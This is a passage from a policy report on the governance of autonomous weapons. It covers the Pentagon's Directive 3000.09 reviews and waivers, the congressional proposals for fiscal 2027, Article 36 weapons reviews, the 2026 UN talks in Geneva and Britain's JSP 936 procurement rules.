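| The drone guards a staffed base and picks incoming drones to ram. An operator watches and can stop it. | Operator-supervised autonomous | No |
| The drone carries a jammer instead of a warhead and picks enemy radars to jam. | Autonomous, using non-kinetic force | No |

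A drone that aborts its attack when jammed and one that searches for new tanks could have identical hardware and differ by a single software setting. The Army could avoid senior review by leaving out the search mode, but jamming would then stop some attacks. If it included the mode, it would need both approvals, even if crews expected to choose the target themselves on nearly every flight. Adding the mode after fielding would also trigger a review, because the update would turn a semi-autonomous weapon into an autonomous one.

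At that review, the officials would need to find human judgement in decisions made before the link failed. A commander might choose a search area of two kilometres by two, a ten-minute limit and a type of vehicle, after checking that no civilians or friendly units were likely to be there. The officials would want evidence that the drone stayed within those limits while jammed and could tell a tank from a tractor without human help. The case would be easier to make for open desert than for the edge of a city.

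The classification of the drone sent against a formation it cannot yet see depends partly on how its crew uses it. The directive treats some missiles that find their target only after launch as semi-autonomous, if crews use them in ways that maximise the chance that only the selected targets are in the sensor's view. That may be realistic for a two-minute flight, but it is much less so after half an hour of circling, when other vehicles could have driven into the area. The directive gives no time or distance at which the weapon becomes autonomous.

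The drone that guards a base is exempt from senior review only while an operator can stop it. If it kept choosing targets after losing its link, the operator could no longer stop it, and the Army would find it hard to argue that the exemption still applied. The simplest solution would be to make the drone stop attacking when the link fails. The drone would also need senior review if the Army wanted it to attack the soldiers who launched the incoming drones as well as the drones themselves.

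### Waivers and the public record

In cases of "urgent military need", any of the four senior officials may ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive one or both of the senior reviews. The directive does not define urgent military need, set an end date for waivers or require a review once the emergency is over.

A waiver leaves in place the requirement for human judgement, the testing duties and the service's duty to arrange a legal review, because these appear in parts of the directive that the waiver clause does not cover. However, the senior officials no longer have to verify that the service met those duties. An untested weapon would still break the rules, but the officials best placed to notice the violation might never review the weapon's file.

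There appears to be no public count of the weapons the officials have approved, rejected or exempted, or of the waivers the Deputy Secretary has granted. A Pentagon spokesperson said in September 2023 that the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Nearly three years later, DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) still described the department as "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive. The Congressional Research Service notes that senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States has developed lethal autonomous weapons.

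The silence makes the process hard to judge. A low number of reviews could mean that the services rarely propose autonomous weapons, classify most of them as exempt, or are discouraged by the prospect of a review. Each explanation would require a different remedy. Some secrecy is reasonable, because an enemy could use a description of how a drone behaves when jammed, but a yearly total of reviews and waivers would reveal much less.

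### What Congress has added since fiscal 2024

Congress has used three successive defence acts to require more information about autonomous weapons. Section 251 of the fiscal 2024 act introduced the 30-day notice of changes to the directive. The Congressional Research Service says the notice must describe each change and give the reasons for it. Section 1066 of the fiscal 2025 act added the annual report on lethal autonomous weapons.

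Section 1061 of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* made a duty to notify Congress of any waiver under the directive part of the US Code, the permanent collection of federal law. It also added legal reviews to the subjects of the annual report, according to a summary of the section. The Institute for Law & AI lists the waiver provision among the parts of the act that matter most for government oversight of AI.

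The committees should learn when the Pentagon changes its rules, what it approves and when it skips a review. They can then hold hearings or withhold money. But as the Congressional Research Service describes the three provisions, none requires lawmakers to agree before the Pentagon acts. The reports go to the committees rather than to the public.

The waiver notice also depends on the directive. If a new version exempted more weapons or abolished the senior review, the Pentagon would need fewer waivers and send Congress fewer notices. Lawmakers would hear about the new version under section 251, but afterwards they could know less about individual weapons than they do now.

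### The drafts for fiscal 2027

In June 2026 the House and Senate armed services committees approved drafts of the next defence act that went beyond reporting requirements. The Senate draft did so in much more detail than the House draft.

Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that the Senate committee was trying to regulate military AI and autonomous weapons for the first time. Its draft, *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), has separate sections on policy for autonomous weapons and AI purchases and on human oversight of the use of force. The Arms Control Association reports that the bill would write the existing senior review into law and specify criteria for testing. The chief operational tester would have to ensure that weapons work as expected against enemies who adapt. People would have to be able to supervise the weapons, stop them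 and take manual control, and the weapons would have to record how they selected targets. The Pentagon would also collect reports of failures and near misses in one place.

The draft urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons. The committee's Republican majority accepted text that came largely from two senior Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The draft also included an outright ban on letting AI decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

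Section 1513 of the House draft covered more kinds of software but imposed fewer rules. According to JED's *House Armed Services Committee Approves FY 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), it would have required the Pentagon to update its policies on autonomous weapons and on AI systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about force. Those systems include targeting software that the current directive leaves out. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called the extension to mission planning a "big change". The Pentagon would still have written most of the detail. For a program that ranks targets, for example, it could have decided how closely an officer had to check the ranking.

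Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat and former Navy combat pilot, supplied much of the Senate draft's language on "ultimate human responsibility". O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* that Kelly's amendment would codify the directive and block the removal of people from the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it, effectively overriding the president's order to revise the directive. This probably overstates the amendment's effect. The directive already permits weapons that select targets without a person's approval, so codifying it would not require a person to approve every attack. The Pentagon could also still revise any part of the directive that did not conflict with the new law.

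Kelly had earlier introduced a separate bill in the U.S. Senate, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*. The committee adopted substantial parts of it, but not all of it. The bill would bar the Pentagon from fielding an autonomous weapon that works without human supervision until the chief operational tester had certified it. Independent testers would first have to attack the weapon with jamming, false signals and other tricks. The certification would also cover retesting after any significant software update or change in the operating environment.

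That check would be tougher than the senior review in some ways and weaker in others. The chief operational tester has less reason to want a weapon in service than an official responsible for acquiring it, and the bill contains no waiver. But supervised weapons would not need the certificate, even if they attacked people, and nobody would have to certify a weapon before development. The design duties are also heavily qualified, since weapons would need a way for people to intervene only "to the maximum extent practicable" and "when appropriate given system design". A developer could argue that a drone built to work without a radio link met those conditions because nobody could contact it.

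Senator Adam Schiff proposed a firmer rule in a Senate bill, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*. It would keep the senior review but prohibit any weapon on an uncrewed platform from selecting and attacking new targets after losing communications. The 2012 directive had a similar rule for semi-autonomous weapons, and Schiff would extend it to autonomous ones. Under the current directive, the Army could ask for approval of the drone that searches for other tanks when jammed, but Schiff's bill would forbid that drone however well it performed in tests. The bill would also require the Pentagon to name a commander who is accountable for each engagement or class of engagements.

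The Senate draft then stalled on 14 July, when a vote to begin debate on it failed by 50 to 46, short of the 60 votes it needed, according to the legislative tracker LegiScan's *US SB4784* (2026). A compromise version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is dated 8 December and was still a bill then. Its titles on procurement and research include sections on the chief operational tester's deputies, a faster testing route for some programmes and autonomy in uncrewed vessels, but none of their section headings mentions the directive or human judgement. This is only weak evidence that the compromise dropped the committees' provisions, since the committees had placed the main ones much later, in Titles XV and XVI. Whether the compromise kept any of them is unconfirmed, so neither committee's draft is a safe guide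 to the final law.

### Should the standard be law or policy?

The main argument for a statute is that it would last. The Pentagon's leaders can rewrite the directive without a vote, and NSPM-11 now requires them to review it every year. They could shorten the list of weapons that need review, drop one of the approving officials or make waivers easier to get. A later administration could reverse those changes just as quickly, but the weapons approved in the meantime would already be in service.

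Trust between lawmakers and the Pentagon was also low when the committees wrote their drafts. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes public disputes over the war with Iran and over the dismissal of military leaders, which some lawmakers consider politically motivated. Lawmakers who doubt the department's leaders have less reason to rely on a policy those leaders control.

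In an internal policy process, officials under pressure to field drones quickly might also underrate the damage a bad weapon could do, though Congress can be impatient for new weapons too. In a letter to the Defense Secretary, Senator Gallego (2026) asked how the new directive would prevent autonomous weapons, semi-autonomous weapons and targeting software from causing attacks on American troops. He warned that an accident could lead allies to restrict American access to bases or airspace, which would give enemies a reason to trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing an accident.

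The main arguments for keeping the standard as policy rather than law are speed and expertise. Congress would find it hard to amend a definition every time the technology changed, and a mistake in the law could last for years. Experts still disagree about how closely bounded a specific target group must be and whether the definitions should cover targeting software, so a statute that copied the current definitions would lock in the parts that most need work. The Pentagon can respond faster to a new kind of jamming or a near miss, if its leaders want to.

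Writing the standard into law would not necessarily make it stricter. The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" would be no clearer in a statute than in a directive. Opponents of autonomous weapons might also dislike a law that formally accepted the weapons and encouraged their use. Probably no one could sue the Pentagon over a missed review, so enforcement would still depend largely on congressional committees.

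These objections apply much more strongly to definitions and technical criteria than to procedure. New sensors do not change which officials must approve a weapon, or the need to test it again after a major update and tell Congress how many weapons went through review. Congress could put those duties into law and leave the Pentagon to define a specific target group or decide how to test a swarm. Congress could also set an expiry date for waivers. Under the current directive, a weapon fielded without senior review because of an emergency could stay in service long after the emergency ends.

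## What do international law and the UN talks require?

No treaty in force deals specifically with autonomous weapons. A state that uses one must still obey the general law of war, and most states are also required by treaty to check each new weapon before they adopt it. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014, and in September 2026 they agreed by consensus on a non-binding text. In November they gave themselves two more years to draft an instrument and put off deciding whether it would be a treaty.

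### The legal review of new weapons

The general duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution require human judgement indirectly, because someone has to assess proportionality, and a commander can do that properly only if they can predict what a weapon will hit. None of these duties requires a person to approve each target.

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to review new weapons before they reach the battlefield. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, or a new means or method of warfare, must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, notes that diplomats in Geneva are referring to these reviews when they discuss legal reviews. The Protocol has more than 170 parties. The duty covers buyers as well as makers, so a state that imports a drone must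 check that the drone is lawful. But each state reviews its own weapons and does not have to publish the results.

A reviewer usually asks:

- Does a treaty ban this type of weapon outright, as treaties ban poison gas and lasers designed to blind?
- Would its normal use cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering?
- Is it indiscriminate by nature, because nobody can aim it at a specific military objective or limit its effects?
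- Would it cause widespread, long-term and severe damage to the environment?

Some reviewers also consider the Martens clause, which protects people under the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience where no treaty covers the case. States disagree about whether a weapon can fail a review on that ground alone.

A reviewer can assess a rifle as an object because a soldier decides later whom to shoot. An autonomous weapon makes part of that decision itself, so the reviewer has to examine how it selects targets. To review the drone that circles for 40 minutes looking for armoured vehicles, a lawyer would need the same kind of test results as the Pentagon's senior officials. The lawyer may find the drone lawful only away from towns. In that case, the review protects civilians only if the commander who launches the drone knows about the condition.

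Researchers have generally counted about 20 states known to have a formal review process, a small fraction of those obliged to conduct reviews. The number may be higher, since some states keep their reviews secret. Many smaller armed forces buy weapons abroad and have few lawyers or engineers who could examine a targeting algorithm.

The United States never ratified the Protocol, so Article 36 does not bind it. The Pentagon has nevertheless required legal reviews since 1974, three years before the Protocol existed. Other treaties and customary law, meaning rules that grow out of the consistent practice of states, prohibit American forces from using certain weapons. The Pentagon reviews weapons before purchase to avoid paying for ones its troops could not lawfully use. The legal reviews under Directive 3000.09 continue this practice. Because these reviews are a policy, the Pentagon could weaken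 them without breaking a treaty, but the prohibitions on using certain weapons would remain.

### Reviewing a weapon that keeps changing

Article 36 suits a weapon that stays the same after legal review, but a drone with regularly updated software keeps changing. The article refers only to a "new" weapon and does not specify how much an existing weapon must change before it counts as new.

A weapon that kept learning during a mission would be even harder to review, because its behaviour could change after testing. Lundgren and Wood argue that such a system almost certainly could not go through the testing and validation that armed forces need before fielding a weapon. They use this to object to definitions of autonomy that require real-time learning, since such definitions would settle the argument over control in advance. Most of the weapons under discussion learn from data before deployment,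 then run fixed software until the next update.

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the UN experts' December draft, calls for states to review any modification that significantly changes how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or its expected effects. A state would not have to review a change to the battery monitor, for example. But the draft lets the state decide what is significant and, like the American rule, does not cover the combined effect of many small updates.

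### From guiding principles to a draft text

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 framework treaty with separate protocols on particular weapons. One protocol bans blinding lasers, and others restrict mines and incendiary weapons. A protocol binds only the states that accept it. The convention has 128 parties, including the United States, Russia and China. They decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

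Informal meetings on autonomous weapons began in 2014. In 2017 they were replaced by a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), made up of government delegations, which uses the term "lethal autonomous weapon systems" (LAWS). In 2019 the convention's parties endorsed 11 guiding principles from the group's work. These affirm that the law of war applies fully to such weapons, that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them, and that states should review new weapons as international law requires. The principles are not binding. Governments that disagreed about almost everything else could accept them because they set no limit on any particular weapon.

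In November 2023 the parties asked the group for something more precise, a set of "elements of an instrument", without prejudging whether the instrument would be a treaty. This was the group's first three-year mandate, according to *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, a briefing by the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, published by Netherlands and You. In den Bosch drew up a "rolling text" from the states' proposals and revised it as the talks went on. The group met formally for 30 days over the three years.

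One important rule became weaker during the talks. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the November 2024 version would have prohibited the use of weapons that operate without context-appropriate human control and judgement. The December 2025 version replaces that prohibition with a statement that human judgement and control "is needed" and a list of measures that states "should" take to ensure it. The remaining bans, such as the one on using weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as the law of war requires, largely restate existing law.

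### "Context-appropriate human judgement and control"

The draft's central phrase, "context-appropriate human judgement and control", is a compromise, and delegations were still arguing about its meaning in September 2025 (Varella, 2025, *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*). Under the December version, such judgement and control is needed to ensure that the use and effects of these weapons comply with international law, in particular the law of war.

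The draft uses "context-appropriate" in the same way that the American standard uses "appropriate", and it is open to the same objection because it sets no minimum level of human involvement.

"Judgement and control" combines "judgement", the word the United States prefers, with "control", the word most campaigners prefer. Read literally, the phrase requires both, so a commander would also need some way to limit what the weapon did after launch. That control could be built in before launch, for example as a time limit, and the draft does not require an operator to watch the weapon continuously.

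The words "use and effects" extend the requirement past launch. A commander's sensible decision to launch would not be enough if the weapon then did things that nobody could have foreseen. However, the words "to ensure compliance" require human judgement only to the extent that the law could not be obeyed without it. A government that believed its machine could follow the law unaided might therefore conclude that very little human involvement was needed. The wording also offers little support for the view that it is wrong in itself for a machine to decide to kill a person.

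The draft then lists five measures. The right-hand column applies them to the drone that hunts tanks.

| Measure in the December 2025 draft | What it could mean for the drone |
|---|---|
| A responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses the legal obligations | A commander decides before launch that tanks in this valley are lawful targets |
| Limits on target types, duration, area and number of engagements | Tanks only, 40 minutes, two kilometres by two, one attack |
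| No significant change to the mission by the system itself, including through real-time learning | The drone cannot add lorries to its targets in flight |
| Timely deactivation, or a mechanism by which the weapon disables or destroys itself | If jamming cuts the radio link, the drone disables itself when its time runs out |
| A defined perimeter, and use only against military objects | The drone turns back at the edge of its search area |

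These measures are more useful than the phrase they explain, because an engineer can build a time limit and a tester can check it. They are also close to the American directive's limits on time and area. The fourth measure is weaker than it may appear because it joins its options with "and/or", so a weapon that nobody could switch off would comply as long as it eventually destroyed itself. The fifth is ambiguous. "Military objects" would normally mean things rather than people, which suggests that states should not use these weapons against soldiers, but this is not explicit in the draft.

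The phrase competed with an older one, "meaningful human control". Article 36, a British campaign group named after the treaty provision, introduced that term in 2013. Its supporters wanted technology that behaves predictably and reliably, users who know what it will do, the ability to intervene in time, and someone accountable for the result. Lundgren and Wood cite the researcher Heather Roff, who later described the term as a "political concept" meant to get states to the negotiating table. It did so, partly because governments could support it without agreeing on what it required. The United States resisted it, but the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and many campaigners still use it.

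### What changed in September 2026

The group officially adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, but delegates had stopped the clock and finished in the early hours of the next day.

The report defines the weapons by what they can do. According to a United Nations transcript of the last day, in den Bosch said for the record that the words "is capable of" apply to the whole definition, and that what a system was designed to do is irrelevant. The chair also said that, much as under the American directive, a system still counts as autonomous if the people planning the attack have named only a class of target and not a particular formation. Lundgren and Wood find the definition far too broad because it covers systems capable of engaging a target in a way that causes death. A missile interceptor could qualify because debris from its targets may fall on a town.

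Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) lists what the group cut at the insistence of certain states, including Russia and the United States. The group removed references to design and development and to ethical considerations, and narrowed the scope from all international law to the law of war. It also removed predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, some of which supporters of meaningful human control had used to help define their term. The following week, Austria complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute.

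The report probably also dropped "context-appropriate" from the central phrase, since both in den Bosch and the Turkish delegate referred to "control and human judgment" when they spoke about the report. Human Rights Watch still counts it as a gain that the report affirms the need for human control and judgement.

A few hours before states adopted the report, Türkiye said that the references to control and human judgement create no legal standard beyond existing law and do not require constant, direct human control. It reads "must" in the text as restating the obligations each state already has. Türkiye is not a party to Additional Protocol I, so on this reading a paragraph on legal reviews would not oblige it to carry out reviews as Article 36 prescribes. Other states accepted the same text but may read it as requiring more.

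### The November 2026 Review Conference

The group's report went to the convention's Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 November. Treaty supporters wanted the conference to open formal negotiations on a binding protocol. The conference ended on 21 November without doing so because opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia, prevented consensus, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

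The parties gave the expert group a mandate to "elaborate" an international instrument in 2027 and 2028. Once the drafting is complete, the group will recommend whether states should adopt the text as a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called the compromise a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate negotiating mandate, and the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots criticised the delay.

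Thöni has a reasonable case. The previous mandate was for elements of an instrument, while the new one is for the instrument itself, so governments will have to turn general statements into provisions that someone could apply. But they disagree most about the postponed question, and any party can still block a treaty in 2028. Until then, a state that opposes binding rules has little reason to resist strong wording, because it can later insist that the wording be voluntary. Austria had warned in September that another mandate merely to deliberate would not resolve the outstanding issues.

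Treaty supporters could negotiate outside the UN talks. Canada and other governments did this in the 1990s, after talks under the same convention had produced only partial limits on landmines. They agreed on a complete ban, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons would probably bind mainly the states least likely to build them, though it might also make the weapons harder to sell and their use more embarrassing.

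### The case for new rules and the case for existing law

The ICRC wants to ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. In August 2026 it joined the UN in asking for two bans, according to JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026), one on weapons whose operators cannot foresee the outcome of using force and another on weapons that deliberately target people. An ICRC expert objected that such weapons reduce human life to data and machine operations.

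In a working paper, the ICRC (2026) proposes limiting the use of the weapons that remained legal to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, which have no civilian purpose. A school becomes a military objective only if soldiers use it, for instance as a barracks, and it stops being one when they leave. Recognising the shape of a tank on camera is much easier than working out who is inside a school. Under this limit, the drone that hunts tanks could remain legal even though hitting a tank would kill the crew, but a version that searched for infantry could not.

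States that want a treaty usually begin by arguing that the drafters of existing law did not have automated targeting decisions in mind. Austria, which led the push at the Review Conference together with Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama, fears a "myriad of national approaches" that would undermine the law. Support for negotiations has grown. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate. A year later, Human Rights Watch counted 76 in favour, including a majority of the convention's parties (70). Stop Killer Robots counted 98 during the Review Conference, but its figure includes states that were merely open to negotiating.

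Russia sees no convincing argument for new restrictions. Its delegate told a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that existing law fully covers weapons that use AI and that such weapons could do less harm, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The delegate agreed that human control is important but wanted each state to choose its own form. At the Review Conference, Russia also raised procedural objections. The United States preferred voluntary norms to treaty prohibitions. In a 2018 paper to the expert group, it argued that autonomy could help protect civilians, for example through munitions that strike more accurately or disable themselves if they miss.

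Other large military powers kept their public positions more open. The United Kingdom wanted a mandate that could win broad support and preserve the September consensus. China supported further development of rules within the convention and asked for a mandate that everyone could accept.

Opponents of a treaty are right that the law already prohibits the worst cases, such as releasing a drone over a city without knowing what it would attack. It is also plausible that a well-tested machine could sometimes distinguish targets better than a frightened soldier. But their argument relies on states honestly applying general rules to complicated software, largely through reviews that few states are known to carry out. A treaty could specify what a review must examine and require states to report that they have done one.

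The proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people would change the law rather than clarify it. Soldiers are generally lawful targets unless they have surrendered or are too wounded or sick to fight, and no existing rule forbids using a machine to select them if it can exclude those who are protected. Evidence about accuracy will not settle the dispute over the ban, because someone who considers it degrading for a sensor to pick out a human being to kill would object even to a machine that never made a mistake.

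### Votes in the General Assembly

The UN General Assembly decides by majority, so opponents cannot block a resolution there, but its resolutions on weapons are not binding. Its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, votes before the full Assembly does. Austria and 43 co-sponsors introduced the first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023, and 164 states supported it in the committee, according to the ICRC. The full Assembly's votes since then have been:

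| Resolution | Adopted | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 78/241 | December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 |
| 79/62 | December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 |
| 80/57 | December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 |

The 2023 resolution asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views, and the 2024 one set up consultations in New York that also included states outside the convention. The 2025 resolution urged the expert group to complete its work with a view to negotiations. Russia opposed all three. The United States voted for the first two and against the third, so its position had hardened a year before the Review Conference. In a June position paper, the ICRC (2026) asked states to pass another First Committee resolution on the urgency of negotiations. The result of the autumn 2026 vote is unconfirmed.

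Fewer governments support a treaty than these majorities suggest. A government can vote for more discussion and still oppose binding rules, as the United States did in 2023 and 2024.

### Voluntary declarations on military AI

The United States has put more effort into a voluntary text, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. It presented the declaration in February 2023 and published a revised version with its first endorsers that November. Nearly 60 states had endorsed it by late 2024. These states agree to carry out legal reviews of new capabilities, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, test systems thoroughly and train the people who use them. They also agree to keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

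Much of this resembles the American directive, but the declaration covers all military uses of AI, including the decision-support systems that the directive and the Geneva talks leave out. Nobody checks whether endorsing states keep their promises, and a state can withdraw at any time. The declaration may be most useful to smaller armed forces that have no policy of their own and need a model to copy.

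The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) began in The Hague in the same month. The Netherlands and South Korea convened the first one, according to the ICRC. About 60 states, including the United States and China, supported its general call to action. A second summit, in Seoul in 2024, produced a more detailed "Blueprint for Action" with a similar number of supporters, but China was not among them. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only about 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the final document, and both the United States and China declined. Support fell as the texts became more specific, which is a bad sign for those who now have to draft an instrument in Geneva.

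The UN is also discussing military uses of AI beyond weapons. The Netherlands and South Korea sponsored a General Assembly resolution on the subject in 2024, and *AI in the Military Domain* (Vestner and Cleobury, 2026) describes recent UN discussions as a new forum for it. Those discussions are at an early stage.

### What the texts ask of buyers and suppliers

None of these texts places a direct duty on a company that sells AI to an armed force. Almost all the instructions in the December 2025 draft are for states. The draft requires states to act against violations by persons under their jurisdiction, who could include a company's staff, but each state would have to do that through its own laws.

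Governments have duties as buyers. Article 36 applies when a state acquires a weapon, so a purchase can trigger a review even if another country has already approved the same product. The draft would also bar states from acquiring autonomous weapons they could not lawfully use, except in small numbers for training and for developing countermeasures. A side event at the March 2026 session covered a SIPRI report on procurement. The event notice from UNODA, the UN disarmament office, describes procurement as the phase in which states specify how people and machines will interact, conduct legal reviews and check that systems work as promised.

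It is less clear whether a state must review software that only gives advice. Article 36 covers means and methods of warfare as well as weapons, and some lawyers argue that a program counts as a means or method of warfare if it strongly influences the choice of targets. A state that disagrees can buy the program without legal review. A general-purpose language model is even harder to fit into these categories because it has no single task.

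Even a careful reviewer may not get the necessary evidence. The supplier usually holds the training data, the error rates and the records of what each update changed, and international law gives the buyer no right to them. Türkiye stated in September 2026 that nothing in the group's report should require anyone to share source code, training data or proprietary technology. A government that wants its lawyers to re-examine a drone after a software update therefore needs a purchase contract that entitles it to this information and to advance notice of the update.

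## How do other countries' standards and buying rules differ?

Most governments with a published policy say that people must remain responsible for the use of force. They describe the human role differently, but they differ more in how they buy weapons and software, because few tell officials what evidence of human control to demand from a supplier. Britain has published some of the most detailed rules on this outside the United States, but several of the provisions most useful to a buyer are only recommendations.

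### Britain's "context-appropriate human involvement"

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe and Responsible* (2022) requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. People can supervise the weapon in real time or set limits on its operation beforehand. The ministry gave the example of a ship under attack from hypersonic missiles, where the ship's defences might have to fire faster than the crew could react. Neither the UK nor the United States requires a person to approve each target.

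In Article 36's *New UK Government position on "autonomous weapons"*, British members of Stop Killer Robots jointly called it significant that the government recognised a line machines should not cross, but complained that the policy lacked detail.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), also known as Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936), combines two rival phrases by making "meaningful human control" the goal and context-appropriate involvement the means of achieving it. The control must cover an autonomous system's operation and effects. On paper, that is more than the American standard requires, but the ministry has not set a minimum level of involvement either.

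JSP 936 keeps much of Britain's older, narrow definition of an autonomous system. The scholar Christian Enemark wrote in *Written Evidence (AIW0004)* that the older definition seemed to cover only weapons controlled by some highly sophisticated future AI. Under Britain's definition, an autonomous system acts on high-level goals and chooses between courses of action, while an automated one only performs pre-programmed actions. Britain would probably classify the Phalanx gun, which the Royal Navy also uses, as automated, although it fits the American definition of an operator-supervised autonomous weapon.

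A defence minister repeated in 2023 that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing them, Forces News reported. JSP 936 applies to AI at any level of autonomy, so the narrow definition does not limit which projects must follow it. A team whose drone uses AI cannot avoid the rules by arguing that the drone is merely automated.

### How Joint Service Publication 936 works

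A joint service publication is a set of internal rules for the ministry and the armed forces, not an act of Parliament. In JSP 936, "must" marks a compulsory step and "should" marks recommended good practice. Its cover note calls it an "aiming point", because many of the tools teams need to follow it were still in development. A team that cannot meet a requirement has to assess and manage the extra risk.

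The latest known version, 1.1, dates from November 2024. The UK Ministry of Defence promised to review the document at least every two years, so a review was due by November 2026. In *The Defence Investment Plan* of June 2026, the ministry also promised clear policy frameworks for dependable AI and its responsible use. It is unconfirmed whether the ministry has published these frameworks.

JSP 936 covers much more than weapons, including software that recognises objects in surveillance images, tools that suggest courses of action to commanders, and language models used in personnel work. It therefore covers targeting software that only advises an officer, which the American directive excludes. It does not cover ordinary search engines or low-risk office tools. When software advises an operator, JSP 936 recommends that the team identify other sources of information and that an expert check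 outputs that support important or risky decisions.

If the British Army wanted the drone that circles for 40 minutes looking for armoured vehicles, the project team would have to document where humans were involved and who was accountable in each planned use. If the Army first planned to use the drone over open desert and later wanted it near a town, the team would have to re-examine both. The team would also have to analyse how work was divided between the drone and its crew, to make sure people remained in control of the drone's effects.

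The project then needs approval. Officials give each use of AI one of five ethical risk ratings, based on how likely harm is and how serious it would be.

| Ethical risk rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Minor or moderate | The service or agency running the project |
| Major | A department-wide body, such as the committee that approves investments |
| Severe or critical | The Second Permanent Under Secretary, a top civil servant, or exceptionally a minister |

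AI that contributes to physical attacks gets "special attention", as do novel or contentious uses. The ministry's AI policy unit must see such projects if the ethical risk is serious enough that the department's top leaders should take responsibility for it. The wording doesn't make clear whether every armed system has to go to the unit or only the riskiest.

The rating measures residual risk, the risk that remains if the safeguards work as intended. For example, a drone with software that keeps it inside a search area would get a lower rating than the same drone without it. If enemy jamming could defeat that software and nobody had noticed, the rating would be too low and the project might never reach the officials who should examine it. In the United States, whether a weapon needs senior review depends instead on its category.

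The ministry also specifies much of the evidence developers must provide. They must keep separate data for training, testing and verifying the software, and reserve the verification data for an independent team. They must show how the system performs across its intended conditions, at the edges of those conditions, and safely beyond them. After an update, they must test both existing and new behaviour, because retraining can make a model fail at tasks it used to do correctly. If a system in service behaves outside acceptable bounds, the armed forces must withdraw it until officials have reviewed it.

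Each of 17 UK defence organisations, including the Army, Navy and Air Force, has appointed a Responsible AI Senior Officer. These officers ensure that their organisations have working AI procedures, and they submit annual statements of assurance backed by evidence that auditors can check. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), the officers do not test or certify individual systems. An officer could therefore honestly report that the Army had good procedures without having judged whether a particular drone was safe.

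The same report describes the effort as being at a "formative stage" and identifies a shortage of qualified staff as the biggest problem. Part 2 of JSP 936, which contains the toolkit for assessing ethical risk, was not publicly available according to *Supporting Resources*, a page produced with the ministry's research laboratory, so outsiders cannot fully check how officials apply the rules. In June 2026 Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow reviewed Part 1's requirements and described practical difficulties in applying them. Pulse Augur, a news aggregator, took the study to mean that assurance methods need more development.

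UK ministers want AI in service sooner. A new taskforce, which reports directly to the head of the armed forces, will develop AI-enabled swarms and planning tools in sprints of six to nine months. Independent testing and full approval would have to fit within that time. Cole and Wilkinson (2026), in *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, argue that the new government's plans for military AI need stronger limits.

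### What British suppliers must show

British buyers must be as confident in AI from outside the Ministry of Defence as in AI developed within it. A minister repeated this in October 2025 when asked about transparency, testing and accountability in defence contracts, according to Parallel Parliament's *Defence* (2025). JSP 936 places the duty on the ministry's own staff, who must pass it on to suppliers.

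Teams that contract for AI must require the supplier to show that it can deliver a product reliable enough for its purpose. For software that affects safety, the supplier must show that it has the right people, processes and experience, as well as evidence for its safety case. A supplier that builds on someone else's model or open-source code must explain convincingly why this does not undermine confidence in the product. The sources of training and test data, including third-party data, must also be documented.

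The British rules are weaker on what happens after delivery. Contract terms "should", but don't have to, consider support throughout the product's life, including access to its data, algorithms and models, and settle who owns these. A British team could follow every compulsory rule on suppliers and still sign a contract that gave it no right to inspect an updated model. It would then struggle to meet its compulsory duties to monitor and retest the system.

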